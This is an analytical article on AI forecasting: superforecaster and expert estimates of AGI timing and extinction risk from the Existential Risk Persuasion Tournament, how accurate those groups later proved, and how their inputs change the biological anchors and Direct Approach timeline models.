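This calculation is rough because medians may not combine the way one person's probabilities do. Suppose three people see no risk without AGI. Ana gives AGI a 10% chance and puts the risk if it arrives at 1%, Ben gives 50% and 0.2%, and Carla gives 90% and 10%. Their median chance of AGI is 50% and their median risk if it arrives is 1%, which multiply to 0.5%. But Ana's and Ben's total risks are both 0.1% and Carla's is 9%, so the median total is 0.1%.

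A more serious problem is that the survey question, unlike the tournament's, did not name AI as the cause of extinction. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%, the same as they gave in the survey assuming AGI. Read literally, those answers would mean that AGI hardly changes the risk of extinction. It's more likely that people took the survey question to be about AI, as Hadshar does, but the claim that superforecasters "more than quadruple" their estimates depends on that reading.

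Forecasters who assume AGI "by 2070" can also still disagree about when it will arrive. An expert may picture AGI in 2035 and a superforecaster in 2065, and the later date leaves much less time for a disaster before 2100. The forecasts for 2200 suggest that this difference matters. With the extra century, the superforecasters' estimate rose from 1% to 3%, while the AI experts' rose only from 6% to 7%. The experts' estimate therefore went from six times the superforecasters' to just over twice.

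So timing may have affected risk estimates more than the calculation implies, but mostly because people disagreed about when AI would become dangerous, and much less because they disagreed about whether AGI would arrive by 2070. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration, too, the skeptics were about as confident as the worried group that highly capable AI would arrive by 2100.

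### Which group was more accurate by mid-2025

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published a study of the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, whose outcomes were known by then. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. FRI reports the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

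| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but these were hardly independent tests, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have done badly on every one.

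Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts in that field.

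Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet individual forecasters in the tournament could not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of the participants' forecasts may have slightly outperformed the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

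Accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about risk, but this is hard to interpret because many of the questions were about energy or weapons, and someone who forecasts hydrogen prices well may have no special insight into AI. The results on the AI questions alone give some reason to trust the experts' timelines more. They give much less reason to adopt the experts' risk estimates, because superforecasters saw little danger even when they assumed AGI would arrive.

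### Where the advanced AI and Bostrom questions stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a single system passing all four of the XPT's tests for advanced AI. Today's best models can almost certainly pass the tests of general knowledge and interview-level programming. In May 2026, the evaluator METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with an 80% success rate. Those tasks are much longer than a typical interview problem.

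The two-hour Turing test and *Montezuma's Revenge* are harder to judge, because somebody has to run them. AI companies have little commercial reason to make a general model learn an old Atari game within 100 hours of play. The official date of "advanced AI" could therefore fall well after systems can meet the criteria. If one system passes all four tests by 2030, that will be at least five years before the superforecasters' 90% range begins, though the experts' range begins in 2029.

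Bostrom doesn't appear to have affirmed that AGI exists, either. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, quotes him as saying that the world seems to be "on the track towards" it. NDTV's *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware* (2026) reported his view that AI agents have attained human-like consciousness for all practical purposes, but a conscious system might still be unable to do most of what people can do.

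Bostrom could also affirm AGI without any further technical advance, by adopting a looser definition. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* discusses a graded scale whose creators, in a 2025 update, counted existing systems as "emerging" AGI but not yet "competent" AGI. If Bostrom accepted the lower grade, the superforecasters' 1% forecast for 2030 would look very bad, even though they might have been right about the kind of AGI they had in mind.

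### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the April and May 2026 wave, superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

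For this question, AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It could cost at most five times as much as human labor. But in a footnote, FRI describes a different standard, which requires AI to beat the best human performance on the vast majority of such work. It's not clear from this which standard the panelists had in mind.

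The median years also leave out the 20% chance that panelists don't agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so they are easy to misread. For experts, an 80% chance of AGI by 2100 with a median year of 2050 implies about a 40% chance by 2050. Superforecasters reach about 40% by 2047. In 2022, superforecasters gave only a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, while AI experts gave 46%. On this rough comparison, superforecasters have moved most of the way to the experts' 2022 position, and the experts have barely moved. But the panel includes different people from the XPT, and agreement among panelists is a different criterion from Bostrom's affirmation.

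Questions of this kind are also easy to report badly. Readers found an error in how the Forecasting Research Institute's introduction to LEAP presented another question that depended on panelists' opinions, and the institute corrected it.

Superforecasters also gave earlier dates than experts on a more concrete question. They expected that by 2028 AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people eight hours, while experts expected this by 2030. Both groups thought that by the end of 2026, the longest tasks AI could complete at that success rate would take people about three and a half hours. The Mythos preview came close to that before the survey closed.

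The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about risk again in May and June 2026, this time assuming either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the experts' median probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Even the higher figure is below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress.

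The pace of progress affected short-run forecasts most. For catastrophe by 2030, the experts gave 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one, about twelve times as much. Panelists reasoned that rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt, though some expected smaller disasters to prompt new safeguards before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance, higher than the experts' 62%, that a smaller AI-driven disaster, killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion in damage, would happen by 2050.

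## What the forecasts imply when put into two models of AI timelines

Three XPT questions covered factors in AI progress: how much developers would spend on training, how cheap computation would become, and how efficient algorithms would get. FRI and Hadshar put the answers into two existing models of AI timelines. With superforecasters' answers, one model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and the other gave 53%, although superforecasters had said 3.75% when FRI asked them directly.

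Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published the biological anchors model in 2020. Epoch released the Direct Approach model in May 2023. Cotra defines TAI as software that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, whereas FRI used a GDP threshold in its survey.

### How the models work

Both models estimate how much computation a developer could afford for one training run in a given year, and compare it with the amount needed to train TAI. The affordable amount is a product of three terms:

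affordable effective computation = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much more each operation achieves than it did in a base year. Suppose a company will spend $100 million, a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, and algorithms are ten times as efficient as in the base year. The company can then buy 10²⁶ FLOP, which achieve as much as 10²⁷ FLOP did in the base year.

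Nobody knows how much computation TAI requires, so both models use a probability distribution. If developers can afford 10²⁷ FLOP in a given year, and 30% of the distribution lies at or below that amount, the chance that TAI is affordable that year is 30%. Cotra built her distribution from biological quantities, including the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime and the computation performed over all of evolution. Epoch extrapolated its distribution from neural scaling laws, which describe how an AI model's errors decrease as developers train it with more computation.

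No XPT question asked about this requirement, so FRI kept Cotra's and Epoch's distributions and replaced only some of the other inputs. The relevant questions were:

- Question 46: how much developers would spend on computation for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050
- Question 47: the lowest price, by the same dates, of a billion operations per second on a widely used processor
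- Question 48: how much less computation it would take, by 2024 and 2030, to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012

Hadshar (2023) explains in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that FRI took the starting levels from the forecasts for 2024. FRI then calculated the constant growth rate that would connect each 2024 forecast to the one for 2050, or for 2030 for algorithms. Cotra's model needs growth rates up to 2100, so six years of expected progress in image classification had to serve as a proxy for 75 years of progress toward TAI.

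### The biological anchors model

Between 31 and 32 superforecasters answered each question. The table compares their median forecasts with Cotra's inputs.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
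| Halving time of the computation needed, through better algorithms | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The doubling time of spending affects the result more than any other input in the table. At the superforecasters' rate, $35 million doubles about three times between 2024 and 2050, to about $300 million. Cotra's $1 billion would double ten times by 2050, to about $1 trillion. Her model caps spending at 1% of the largest national economy, which would be roughly $500 billion, still more than a thousand times the superforecasters' figure.

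Cotra worked backward from what a company might pay for a transformative model. She thought that by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a project, including about $100 billion on computation for the final training run. Many XPT forecasters instead multiplied current costs by a modest factor. Their teams argued that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would keep language models small. One team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind had released in 2022.

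Cotra's figure for FLOP per dollar is more than five times the superforecasters'. Hadshar attributes most of the gap to bulk discounts, because the XPT question was about retail prices. But Cotra estimated that those discounts account for a factor of two to three, which leaves another factor of two to three to explain. Some forecasters also relied on old data and unknowingly predicted that future chips would offer worse value than existing ones. Over the longer run, Cotra put more weight on new technologies such as optical computing.

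Algorithms were the only area where superforecasters expected faster progress than Cotra did. The two forecasts are hard to compare because Cotra started with halving times of 13 to 16 months on narrow tasks, then lengthened them on the assumption that progress toward TAI would be slower. When Hadshar lengthened the superforecasters' halving time in a similar way, from 1.6 to 2.7 years, the model's results did not change significantly.

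| Inputs | TAI affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Implied median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters', median | 3% | 20% | 60% | 2090 |
| Superforecasters', most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | 2065 |
| Superforecasters', most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The 2050 in the top row is Cotra's overall judgment from 2020, which she revised to 2040 in 2022. Hadshar's figure of about 2090 for the median superforecaster inputs is reasonable, because a straight line between 35% in 2070 and 60% in 2100 crosses 50% in 2088.

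Hadshar treats the aggressive and conservative rows as a 90% confidence interval for the median estimate, which is misleading. The aggressive row combines the typical superforecaster's 5th percentile for hardware prices with the 95th percentiles for spending and algorithms. If the three were independent, the chance of all of them turning out at least that favorable would be 1 in 8,000. These percentiles also describe individual forecasters' uncertainty, not uncertainty about the group's median.

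Too few AI experts answered these questions for a separate analysis, so Hadshar pooled experts from all fields, 14 to 21 people per question. These experts' inputs were closer to Cotra's but produced similar results, except that their most aggressive forecasts gave a 51% chance by 2050, slightly more than Cotra's own.

### The Direct Approach model

Epoch took its default inputs from historical trends and did not present the model's output as its staff's considered view. The table below follows Hadshar (2023), *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*. Its input ranges are 80% intervals for Epoch and 90% intervals for the XPT groups. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so algorithmic progress of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year is an efficiency gain of about 58% a year.

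| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts, all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34–91.4% | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% |
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21–0.65 or 0.35–0.75 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Median year of TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| TAI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
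| TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| TAI by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Growth in spending again matters most, closely followed by algorithmic progress, while the starting cost hardly matters. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did but slower progress than Epoch did. Epoch's estimate is higher because it used a study that found faster progress and came out in December 2022, after the tournament had closed.

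FRI found no XPT question comparable to the Direct Approach model's hardware input, so it kept Epoch's assumption. Superforecasters' pessimism about the price of computation therefore affects only the biological anchors result. This is probably one reason their median is earlier under the Direct Approach (2065) than under biological anchors (2090).

The post gives the range for Epoch's algorithmic input as 0.21–0.65 in its summary and appendix, but as 0.35–0.75 in its main table. The December 2022 study reported the second range for computer vision. If Epoch's range starts at 0.21, it overlaps with the XPT experts' range, which ends at 0.23, contrary to Hadshar's claim that neither XPT group's range overlaps with Epoch's.

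The post's caveats also give the model's results as 35% for superforecasters and 46% for experts by 2070, but its tables show 53% and 65%. The tables are almost certainly right, because Hadshar got about 54% and 64% when rerunning the model with only people who had also answered the postmortem survey. The 35% matches the superforecasters' result in the biological anchors post, so the sentence in the caveats may have come from there.

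### Why these are not the forecasters' own timelines

A superforecaster can accept every number in her column and still reject the result, because she may think that TAI needs far more computation than Cotra or Epoch assumes, or that computation would not be enough without new ideas. Hadshar judges from the tournament discussions that most participants would not have accepted either model's assumptions. The survey answers support this. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, well below 35% and 53%, even though the AGI question is easier to satisfy than the one about GDP growth.

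Combining one person's spending forecast with another person's estimate of the requirement is also risky. Companies will spend more if they think TAI is within reach, and Cotra's forecast assumes they have this incentive. A superforecaster who came to accept her requirement would probably expect much higher spending. The medians of 2090 and 2065 therefore combine beliefs that few people may hold at the same time, and they are probably too late for anyone who accepts the rest of the model.

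Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who then worked at OpenAI and had reviewed the biological anchors post, objected that the exercise left out the most important input. When he kept Cotra's other inputs but replaced her distribution for the training requirement with one he found reasonable, the median moved to about 2030. A more extreme distribution could push the median arbitrarily far into the future.

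Hadshar agreed that the requirement matters more than the other inputs and is more subjective, but said the others still matter to people who share Cotra's view of it. For them, using the superforecasters' numbers moves the median about 40 years later. Another commenter thought these numbers would noticeably delay even Kokotajlo's timeline, because they include little growth in spending. The commenter added that forecasters who shared Kokotajlo's view of the requirement would probably predict more spending.

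The spending forecasts also baffled Kokotajlo. He first wrote that even the most aggressive forecasters expected the largest training run in 2032 to cost only $140 million. Josh Rosenberg of FRI corrected him, saying that the 95th percentile forecast for 2030 was $250 million and the median was $100 million. Kokotajlo apologized but still thought both figures were far too low.

His mistake points to a weakness in FRI's conversion. He had extrapolated from the constant doubling times in Hadshar's table, which spread growth evenly up to 2050, whereas superforecasters expected most of it to come early. Starting from $35 million, a doubling time of 8.4 years gives about $57 million in 2030, little more than half of what the median superforecaster predicted. The model therefore used lower figures for the 2020s than the forecasters had given.

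Someone defended the forecasters by noting that they had answered before ChatGPT was released and before there was any solid information about GPT-4. Kokotajlo replied that Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computing.

Hadshar also published a personal assessment, warning that working with FRI might have biased it. She expected Cotra to be more accurate on spending and hardware, and the XPT forecasters to be more accurate on algorithms. Her own inputs included a $650 million training run in 2025, spending that doubles every three years, and algorithmic halving times of 1.3 to 2.3 years. These gave a 53% chance that TAI would be affordable by 2050, a little above Cotra's 46%. She didn't adopt this as her timeline because she had not formed a view on the training requirement.

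### How the inputs compare with recent estimates

The superforecasters' spending forecast was already too low when they made it. They expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch's estimates of the cost of training GPT-4 in 2022 range from $43 million to $50 million.

Costs then rose quickly. Epoch AI, as the group now calls itself, estimates that xAI spent $490 million on training Grok 4, released in 2025. The estimate assumes 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips at about $2 an hour, and is uncertain because xAI's public statements were vague. If it is roughly right, Cotra's $1 billion was about double the actual cost, and the superforecasters' figure, for one year earlier, was one-fourteenth of it. Hadshar's $650 million was closest. Grok 4 also cost more than the $300 million that superforecasters expected for 2050, even after adjusting for inflation.

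Estimates of how fast costs are growing vary. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a rate of 3.5 times a year, or a doubling every six or seven months. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch data up to July 2026, finds that the cost of the most expensive known run has grown about tenfold since GPT-4 came out in 2023, or roughly doubled every year. Both rates are much faster than those implied by the superforecasters' 8.4-year doubling time and Cotra's 2.5-year one, and both exceed Epoch's own range of 34–91.4% a year.

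But the models need growth rates for many decades, and recent rates can't last that long. If costs grew 3.5-fold every year from $490 million in 2025, the largest run would cost more than $250 billion in 2030. Companies can still spend more on a single run. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, for experiments and serving customers as well as training, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

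Hardware has also improved faster than either forecast. In 2023, Epoch AI estimated that a dollar bought 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, already more than Cotra had predicted for 2025 and six times what superforecasters had predicted for 2024. Epoch finds that the performance a dollar buys has since doubled every 1.7 years, compared with 2.5 years in Cotra's forecast and 4.1 in the superforecasters'. This is weak evidence about the trend to 2050 because it covers only three years and most of the gain came after mid-2024, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It also measures the average chip sold, whereas the XPT asked about the cheapest computation on a widely used processor.

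Both forecasts of algorithmic progress look too slow. A common estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, or halves about every seven and a half months. Superforecasters expected halving to take 1.6 years and Cotra expected 2 to 3.5, so Hadshar was right to expect the XPT figure to be closer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates an even faster fall, of 16- to 60-fold a year, for models from 2023 to 2025. But it measures the computation needed to match abilities that earlier models already had, which may fall faster than the computation needed to reach new ones.

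### The 2026 review of biological anchors

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (March 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that Cotra was right about the importance of computation and close on spending and hardware prices, but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%.

Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time applies only from 2025, so it need not conflict with Alexander's praise for the spending forecast. Before then, she expected the cost of the largest run to more than double each year, from at least $20 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025.

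Alexander traces the error on algorithms mainly to one paper, which measured how quickly researchers had reduced the computation needed to match AlexNet. Later research found that progress is much slower on easy tasks like this one than on hard ones. Cotra had expected progress toward TAI to be slower than on narrow benchmarks, so she adjusted in the wrong direction. XPT question 48 used the same AlexNet benchmark, so even a perfect answer would probably have been too low an input for either model.

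These errors compound when the rates are multiplied to give yearly growth in effective computation. The superforecasters' three rates give about twofold growth, and Cotra's rates from 2025 on give between 2.1-fold and 2.5-fold. Alexander, using Epoch's figures, puts actual growth at 10.7-fold a year, with 3.6 times as much computation used three times as efficiently. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which would raise the total to about 15-fold.

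Alexander also reports that John Crox put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model and got AGI in about 2030. In Crox's calculation, the growth rates alone moved the date when AI could automate the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from his judgment that AI systems could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks in 2024, which lowered his estimate of the computation needed for full automation.

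Faster growth also makes errors in the training requirement matter less for timelines. If TAI needs a thousand times more computation than estimated, it arrives about ten years later when effective computation doubles every year, but only about three years later when it grows tenfold every year. Nobody can check an estimate of the requirement until someone trains a transformative system, but Alexander thinks Cotra's average may turn out to be about right, though he allows that this could be luck.
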